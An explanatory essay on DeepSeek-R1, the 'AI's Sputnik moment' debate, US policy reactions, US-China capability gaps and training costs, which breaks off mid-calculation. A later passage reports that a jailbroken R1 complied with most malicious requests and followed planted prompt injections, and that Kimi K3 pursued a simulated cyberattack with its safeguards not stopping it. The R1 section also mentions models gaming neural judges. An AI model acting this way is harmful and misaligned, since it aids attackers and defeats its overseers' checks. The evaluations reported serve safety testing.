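# The "DeepSeek is AI's Sputnik moment" claim and its skeptics

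## DeepSeek-R1 and the reactions of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best model OpenAI then offered the public, and let anyone download it for free. Six days later the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the phrase was repeated on the floor of the US Senate the next day. A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible technical success that shocks a country into a large national effort. China analysts and AI researchers soon disputed that R1 was one, along with the very low training cost that newspapers quoted and the conclusion that American limits on chip sales to China had failed.

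Sputnik 1 was a metal sphere about the size of a beach ball, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957, before the United States had launched any satellite. It carried little more than a radio transmitter, but the rocket that launched it was frightening because a rocket of that size could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Two months later the first American attempt blew up on the launch pad in front of television cameras, and politicians spent the next few years arguing about a "missile gap", which was actually in America's favour. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The Pentagon set up the research agency now known as DARPA. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon.

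DeepSeek is an odd counterpart to the Soviet space programme because it was privately funded. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* calls it an arm of the fund. In ChinaTalk's interview *DeepSeek*, the technology investor Kevin Xu says Liang looked for venture capital and found none. The fund paid instead, which left DeepSeek's roughly 150 engineers under no pressure to sell anything. They also had their own data centre, which Xu thinks originated in the fund's trading business around 2019.

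DeepSeek (2024) announced its general language model, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024. Such a model starts as a base model, a network trained on an enormous body of text (14.8 trillion word fragments for V3) until it can plausibly continue any passage, but not yet trained to answer questions or follow instructions. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one word fragment, which saves a good deal of computing. DeepSeek published the parameters, making V3 an open-weight model that anybody with the hardware can download and run. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*, the licence permits commercial use and modification but forbids military applications. OpenAI sold access to its leading models but did not publish their parameters.

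Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which comes from chips. The American company Nvidia supplies most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800 chips. Liu and Widder explain in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Nvidia built the H800 to reduced specifications so it could keep selling to China under those rules. The H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

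### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not explain how it had built the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek built R1.

DeepSeek's researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They trained V3's base model by reinforcement learning on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded those that reached the correct result. Attempts that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer earned a second reward. At this stage the researchers gave the model no worked solutions. They also decided against using another neural network as the judge, because a model in training tends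 to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

Each attempt gets a score, called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the problem has no effect because all the advantages are zero. Older methods run a second large model alongside the first to estimate how good an answer will be. Comparing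 attempts with one another makes the second model unnecessary.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Its written reasoning grew longer, although the researchers had not asked for length, and the model began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. The reasoning was also unpleasant to read, because it switched languages mid-argument and was poorly formatted.

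For R1, the researchers therefore went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages. They first fine-tuned it on a few thousand long worked solutions in a readable format, including some R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up. They then applied the same reinforcement learning as before, but added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. In the third stage, they had the resulting model write many answers to each problem and kept about 600,000 that were correct and legible. They added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other everyday tasks, and retrained V3's base model on the combined set. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which covered general helpfulness and safety as well as mathematics and code. This time they used neural networks to score the general answers.

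The paper sets R1's scores beside those of the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems, %) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems, %) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software, %) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
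| Aider-Polyglot (code editing in several languages, %) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and OpenAI's o1 scored about the same in mathematics and contest programming, where differences of a point or so are meaningless on tests this small. o1 was clearly ahead on factual recall and on one of the two tests of practical software work. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the two models were not tested in a single trial under the same conditions. Still, the results support the abstract's limited claim that R1 is comparable to o1 "on reasoning tasks".

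DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1, made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to pass on some of its abilities. The researchers fine-tuned existing open models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and the American company Meta's Llama family on the same 800,000 examples. One of the distilled models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, scored 47.0%. For a small model, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning and cost less.

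### From release to sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Some people later suspected that the company had picked the date for effect. Xu thought this silly, and told ChinaTalk that the day after Christmas, when V3 came out, and inauguration day were about the worst dates a company seeking Western attention could choose. Xu said people in the West took about a week to grasp R1's significance.

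On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, chiefly for OpenAI. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the plan depended on buying vast quantities of Nvidia's chips.

Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*. On Sunday the 26th, Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). On Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would keep needing so many of its chips. Much of the alarm rested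 on a training cost of $5.6 million, but DeepSeek had given that figure only for the single training run that produced the released V3 model.

Feng Ji, the creator of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek would shape China's destiny. Liu and Widder recount that in February China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere and put the country ahead of the United States.

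### Washington's response

Trump spoke to House Republicans at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami, at 5:33 p.m. on the day of the sell-off. In a widely quoted passage, he said that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". The official text is *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents.

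Trump had begun, though, by welcoming the news. He told the audience he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method of AI, and said "I view that as a positive, as an asset", because American companies would adopt the method too and get the same result for less. He qualified this with "if it's true" and said nobody really knew. After the line about the wake-up call, he repeated that it "could be very much a positive development." He did not mention Sputnik. His remedy was to "unleash our tech companies", and earlier in the speech he had boasted of revoking President Biden's AI regulations and promised tariffs on foreign chips.

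Outlets differed in how they presented Trump's two reactions, that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" and that it was a positive development. The Hill put only the warning in its headline and left the positive reaction to the body of the report. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) put the positive reaction in the headline and the warning in the body. Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, covered both. The warning lasted, and Liu and Widder, looking back almost two years later, quote a Democrat using the phrase "wake-up call".

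Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated Andreessen's phrase on the Monday. According to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told colleagues that "today's announcement from China" had been called AI's Sputnik moment. R1 had been released a week earlier, so Schumer seems to have dated the event from the fall in the market, as others did.

On Tuesday 28 January, Schumer expanded on the comparison. He said that Sputnik had started a space race, "and America won", and that DeepSeek's announcement had now made it "all but official" that China was catching up in AI (Congressional Record, 2025). In the version his office published, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he went on to warn that it would be far worse than DeepSeek if China were first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning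 AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He asked Republicans to help "pass the legislation and make the investments necessary for the U.S. to win". Of all the early reactions, this call for legislation and investment most resembles the American response to Sputnik in 1958.

Whereas Schumer wanted public investment, Howard Lutnick wanted tariffs and stricter enforcement of the export controls. Trump had nominated Lutnick, a Wall Street executive, to run the Commerce Department, which administers those controls. At the confirmation hearing on Wednesday 29 January, the Republican senator John Curtis doubted that China had built a cheaper and better model, and Lutnick replied that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it", according to the transcript from Curtis's office. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025) reported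 Lutnick's testimony that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and "found their ways around" the rules, and that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us". Lutnick compared export controls without tariffs to whack-a-mole, according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*, because China would find a way round in one place when blocked in another.

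The division did not strictly follow party lines. At the same hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said that the job of controlling exports had just become "a lot bigger", though she wanted the rules made by consensus with industry (Senate Commerce Committee, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2025). The Republican Josh Hawley went much further than Lutnick and introduced a bill that day to cut China off from American AI development (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, wanted to keep the most advanced American models out of Chinese hands but was not yet sure what had happened. He asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (Bloomberg Government,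 *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, 2025).

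## Was it a Sputnik moment? The case for and the case against

Andreessen's comparison caught on partly because it seemed to fit. Many Americans had assumed their country was far ahead of China in AI, and R1 publicly made that lead look small. Some who liked the analogy added that the Sputnik scare had done the United States a lot of good.

Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025) that alarm over Sputnik took the United States from second place in space to the Moon in twelve years, and he hoped DeepSeek would have the same effect. He thought the analogy was imprecise and probably too weak, because a lost rocket takes a year to replace, whereas software can reach billions of phones at once, and whoever builds the leading models will influence what people are told about subjects like Tiananmen Square. Rampell wanted the government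 to encourage open-source AI and regulate lightly, and he praised Trump for throwing out Biden's AI orders. This is an odd lesson to draw from Sputnik, which Washington answered with new agencies and a great deal of public money. But it suited his firm, which invests in technology start-ups, because many start-ups build on models they did not train, and cheap open models cut their costs.

In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria argued that the episode was in some ways bigger than Sputnik. He reasoned that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, while DeepSeek was a private company doing well in the most important technology of the future. He wrote that the assumption of a safe American lead "now looks like hubris", but admitted that nobody knew exactly what the model had cost, or how much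 DeepSeek had relied on American models or quiet help from the state.

The most detailed case for the comparison was The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment*. It said that American labs had supposedly been two to three years ahead, yet R1 matched o1 on many tasks at 2 percent of the price. It concluded that no lab could keep a lasting technical lead. The article also compared a language model to a phone's operating system, on which other people build their products, and argued that if American companies kept their best models closed, developers in countries that wanted good AI cheaply would build on Chinese ones. It suggested that Washington might need ways to control the technology other than restricting hardware.

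### The skeptics' objections

Sputnik was the first satellite in orbit, while R1 roughly equalled a model that OpenAI had already released. Huw Roberts thought this difference decisive. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, he reserved the term for an event in which China surpassed the United States, and described two ways it might happen. Chinese companies might use cheap models across the economy so much better than American companies did that a productivity gap slowly opened. Or Chinese scientists might make a breakthrough with another kind of AI, such as brain-inspired systems, while American companies kept enlarging their existing models.

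Roberts's standard seems too strict. A rival that has only drawn close can still frighten a country into acting, and Schumer was asking for legislation two days after Andreessen's post.

Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had different objections. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* contrasts Sputnik, which owed little to American expertise, with DeepSeek's models, which ran on American chips and drew on American research. Atalan also thought a single launch was a poor model for a contest in which labs keep improving on each other's work. Atalan called R1 "not a Sputnik moment, yet", but still asked more of the government than Rampell, who half accepted the analogy. To prevent a real Sputnik moment, Atalan wanted tax credits for open-source AI, investment in infrastructure, better testing of models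 for bias, and narrower but better-enforced export controls.

DeepSeek also published its model and methods, whereas the Soviets kept even the name of Sputnik's chief designer from the public. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, suggested calling R1 a "Google moment" instead, because Google had shown how much clever engineering could get out of cheap machines. American companies could adopt whatever DeepSeek had done better, and as Roberts noted, they had more computing power.

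Three other Chinese labs had announced models in January that they said could match o1, and Atalan thought the government had probably orchestrated the releases, but gave no evidence. Kevin Xu told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies hurry to ship their work before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January in 2025, just as American companies do before Christmas. That is enough to explain several releases in one month. The government had noticed DeepSeek by then, because Premier Li Qiang had invited Liang to a meeting with people from several fields. Liang reportedly asked for more chips there, which sounds more like a company short of supplies than one carrying out a government plan.

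Xu, who runs an investment fund, warned against drawing conclusions about China from a company as unusual as DeepSeek. Its researchers could try an idea without waiting weeks for chips, and it didn't have to answer to investors, whereas labs such as Moonshot did. He also thought it was a mistake to treat DeepSeek as another product of Chinese industrial policy. The chipmaker SMIC had used state subsidies and experienced engineers from abroad to copy something that already existed, but nobody yet knew how to build more advanced AI.

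Xu was right about how DeepSeek worked, but more conventional Chinese companies soon produced strong models too. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its maker, Z.ai, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had $105 million of revenue in 2025. Moonshot made the model that revived talk of Sputnik in 2026.

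DeepSeek's staff are less unusual than its finances. In a 2025 podcast from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart, a national-security scholar there, described a study of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Her assistant found biographical data for 201 of them. Nearly all had trained substantially in China, and more than half had trained nowhere else. China can presumably staff several leading labs this way.

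Zegart also reported that DeepSeek had surprised investors and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. This hardly distinguishes R1 from Sputnik, though people often cite it against the analogy. The Soviet Union had announced its satellite plans well before the launch, and it was mostly the public that was shocked. Zegart herself thought DeepSeek "a big deal", partly because it had caught the government off guard. She proposed more federal money for basic research at universities. She might be expected to favor this because she works at one, but it is also much closer to what Congress did in 1958 than anything Rampell proposed.

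### American anxiety and talk of a race

Kenan Malik, a columnist at the *Observer*, argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025) that the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. He wrote that R1 was no cleverer than existing chatbots and just as prone to making things up. In an audit by the ratings company NewsGuard, DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims in response to 30% of questions and gave no answer to 53%, compared with 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. Malik thought the real novelty was the low cost, which undermined Silicon Valley's claim that only vast spending could produce good AI. He wrote that if an American university had built R1, people would have celebrated it without the global tumult.

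Malik is probably right about that, but the same was true of Sputnik, whose impact in 1957 came mostly from anxiety about a rival. He himself quotes a confidential White House report of the time that expressed concern about "American prestige", and the missile gap was imaginary.

Chinese state media also rejected the comparison, for their own reasons. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributed the comparison to a Cold War mentality and traced DeepSeek's openness to thousands of years of Chinese civilisation. But the article opens with a list of Chinese breakthroughs that includes hypersonic systems, and Xinhua had earlier portrayed China as ahead.

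Liu and Widder studied this kind of talk more systematically. They compared what four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1: the US government, Xinhua's website, American users of Reddit and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at how each group connected a physical thing, such as a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights, with a political story. The Nvidia chip meant something different to each of them:

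| Group | Main view of the chip |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhua's website | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | Continued dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software |

These labels give only the dominant view in each group, and neither Reddit nor Zhihu represents the general public. Still, the engineers on Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek were more sober about it than Chinese state media were.

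Liu and Widder conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. In their account, officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. American officials, for instance, saw a lab do well with downgraded chips and took this as a reason for more controls. This account is convincing but incomplete, because people can also measure which country has the better models and by how much.

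### How far behind were Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale of general ability. On this scale, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. So the lead of two to three years that R1 supposedly destroyed had not existed for some time, and may never have existed.

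R1 scores 139.3 on the scale, close to the 142.7 that Epoch AI gives o1 in a later edition of the data. The best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals roughly three months of progress, and the margins of error just overlap. But Chinese labs did not stay that close during 2025. In December their best models scored about 145, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, while the best American model scored 154.

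CAISI reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less money. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick, by then its secretary, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Epoch's independent figures point the same way. But CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

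### Kimi K3 and the return of the phrase

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, recalled the Monday when Nvidia's shares fell sharply. The analytics firm GlobalData found that several prominent people on social media were again speaking of an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and titled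 a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Whether K3 had caught up with the leading US models depends heavily on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published for K3, its model. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on only 12. Moonshot had chosen the tests, and 24 of the 35 measured vision or work as an agent. None covered cybersecurity, and hardly any covered serious mathematics.

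Independent indexes disagree as well. The company Artificial Analysis averages a set of tests with weights it picks itself, and more than half the weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems. Epoch instead estimates a difficulty D for each test and a capability C for each model, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the method takes account of difficulty, a model gains little from doing well on tests that most others also pass. This makes Epoch's index the better guide to general ability, while the one from Artificial Analysis may be nearer to everyday usefulness.

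Other estimates from 2026 use different models and tasks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on cybersecurity. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave his overall judgement in *On Kimi K3*. The newest estimate, from late November, is in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* by Ahmed (2026), who blames export controls, an American crackdown on distillation and other factors.

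| Source | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
| Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's method | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, overall judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Ahmed | Chinese models, outlook in November | Up to 9 |

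Most of these put the gap at between four and nine months, about the same as before R1. The low figure comes from the index that favours the kind of work K3 is best at. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at 3 percent in October, the lowest on record, but a percentage difference in performance can't be converted directly into months. Mowshowitz also remarked that "the months are denser now", so a six-month gap may matter more than it used to.

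Nearly all these figures measure how long ago American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. The analyst scaling01 also made a less reliable forecast that Chinese labs would need about nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### Racing and open weights

People who work on AI safety had a different complaint, that the Sputnik comparison encouraged haste. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, argued in January 2025 that a developer who feels well ahead can take the time to be careful, while one who feels level with a rival will be tempted to cut corners. What people believe about the gap matters more here than its size. Zegart, for example, told the podcast that she used to lean towards "pausing, protecting", and that DeepSeek had convinced her this was misguided, because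 the knowledge would spread anyway and the United States had better stay ahead and set the standards. But the same argument gives China equal reason to try to get ahead.

Safety researchers also worry about open weights, which nobody can take back once they are released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous use or cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the developer will probably never know. Xu called this "the beauty and curse" of open source.

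The safeguards on DeepSeek's models were weak to begin with. In February 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, appeared on ChinaTalk, where the subjects he discussed included DeepSeek's models providing information about bioweapons (Schneider, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that version of R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that CAISI had planted in the material they were working on.

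Kimi K3 made the worry more concrete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A real company would be harder to break into because the simulated network had no active defenders, but a model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous to release.

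Defenders of open models reply that the benefits spread just as widely. Anyone can run R1 without sending data to China or paying an American company, and Xu found that it was less censored on his own laptop than on DeepSeek's website. Outsiders can also examine an open model. The British and American testers could run only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. Publishing the weights would largely solve that problem. But DeepSeek released its weights without its training data, so outsiders can't check what went into the model.

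Companies on both sides of this argument have a financial interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and free ones take away their customers. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes a critic who thinks their chief executives lobby against open weights for that reason. Meta, which gave its Llama models away, had the opposite interest, and Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if everyone was going to use one open model, it ought to be American. Xu had heard Meta argue this before, whenever regulators targeted it, and called it the "Xi or me" argument.

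## What the $5.6 million paid for, and what R1 owed to OpenAI's models

The $5.6 million training cost that alarmed investors in January 2025 was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month before R1 came out. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the GPU hours used to train the model (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) by $2, the assumed hourly rent of an H800. DeepSeek had its own data centre, so the total is a hypothetical rental bill. At $3 an hour, it would have been $8.4 million.

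R1's own training cost remained unknown until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* uses the same method and the same $2:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training to answer questions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
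| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 researchers disclosed that the total covered only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The researchers also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and the $10,000 for V3's last stage presumably doesn't include the cost of building that model.

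The $294,000 figure for R1 is similarly narrow. The table counts only H800s, so it leaves out DeepSeek's first trials of the method, which used older A100 chips and a model with 30 billion parameters. The summary above Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said DeepSeek had made R1 "for $300,000", repeating January's mistake on a smaller scale. The article itself explained that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

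### Could V3 have cost so little?

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs, partly because V3 was so good for the money. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train and did much worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better design and checked whether DeepSeek's figures were consistent with each other.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per word fragment for every parameter in use. Two of them go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. For V3 this gives

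6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion fragments ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 chips for a little under two months. Epoch AI assumed that each chip could do at most 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so the whole cluster could have done about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 55 days. Training V3 needed only 23% of that. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

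Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* accepts the $6 million figure but points out that the check has a limit. Anyone can count a published model's parameters, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for how much text it was trained on. The figures are consistent and plausible, but not proven.

Most of the saving came from using only part of the model at a time. Most of V3's parameters belong to small networks called experts. Each of 58 layers has 256 experts, plus one that processes every fragment of text. For each fragment, a routing function scores the 256 and picks the best eight. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per fragment, which takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed to use them all. If the router kept picking the same few experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle, so after each training step DeepSeek's software made overloaded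 experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

The design reduces arithmetic but adds a lot of data traffic, because the experts sit on different chips. Epoch AI estimated that sending the fragments to their experts would have taken over 11 days on the cluster's main network, and training requires several such transfers. The H800's slow links made this a problem. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data was moving, and arranged the routing so that a fragment's experts tended to be close together. Even so, the traffic probably explains much of the 77% of capacity that went unused.

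DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been usual. These numbers take half as much memory, and Nvidia's chips can multiply them about twice as fast, but rounding errors can spoil the training. DeepSeek's researchers said their run was the first to show that the method worked on an extremely large model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that leading American labs had been doing it for some time. Both may be right, since American labs publish little about how they train their models.

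### The cost of a model and the cost of a company

Patel and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole enterprise. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million. They compared quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 to mistaking one item on a product's bill of materials for the price of the whole product. These are outside estimates, and Amodei, who also used the figure of 50,000 chips, said he couldn't be certain it was true.

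Even if the estimates are exactly right, they don't contradict DeepSeek's. The $1.6 billion is for the whole company and the $5.6 million is for one training run, so the larger figure doesn't prove that DeepSeek lied about the smaller one. At full strength, 50,000 chips would complete 2.788 million GPU hours of work in about 56 hours. In practice they could not have done so, because many were weaker models, they were not all in one place, and the fund needed some for trading. But the calculation shows how small a part of a lab's work the final run is. The rest of the time, the chips run experiments, serve users, and train models that fail or are not ready for release. One of DeepSeek's best ideas, a way to compress the data a model stores about a conversation, took a team several months to develop.

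People made the same mistake in the other direction when they compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best American models, which Amodei said had cost his company "a few $10M's" to train. V3's final run was therefore several times cheaper, which is a good result but far from a thousandfold saving. Amodei also guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly did.

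Prices also misled people. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million word fragments of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch AI thought most of this gap was OpenAI's profit margin, while Patel and colleagues suspected DeepSeek of selling at cost to win customers. They added that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. It beat R1 on the only three tests Google reported, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed the model.

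However, Patel and colleagues seem to have been wrong about why the first version of the R1 paper did not mention how much computing the training had taken. They concluded that DeepSeek was hiding the size of its fleet, but according to the figures it published in September, the training used 512 chips for less than 12 days, which would not have revealed the fleet's size. In January, Epoch AI had guessed that the training cost about $1 million, assuming that the model wrote far more attempts at each step than it did. Amodei had said that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". He thought reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and that this would soon stop being true.

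### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei mainly argued that even a genuine $5.6 million should not have surprised anyone. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote his essay in late January 2025, so at that rate an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much.

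V3 was not as good as Sonnet, in Amodei's view. He put the difference at a factor of two, meaning that a model of V3's quality should need only half as much computing. Taking the upper figure for the fall in costs,

4 × 2 = 8,

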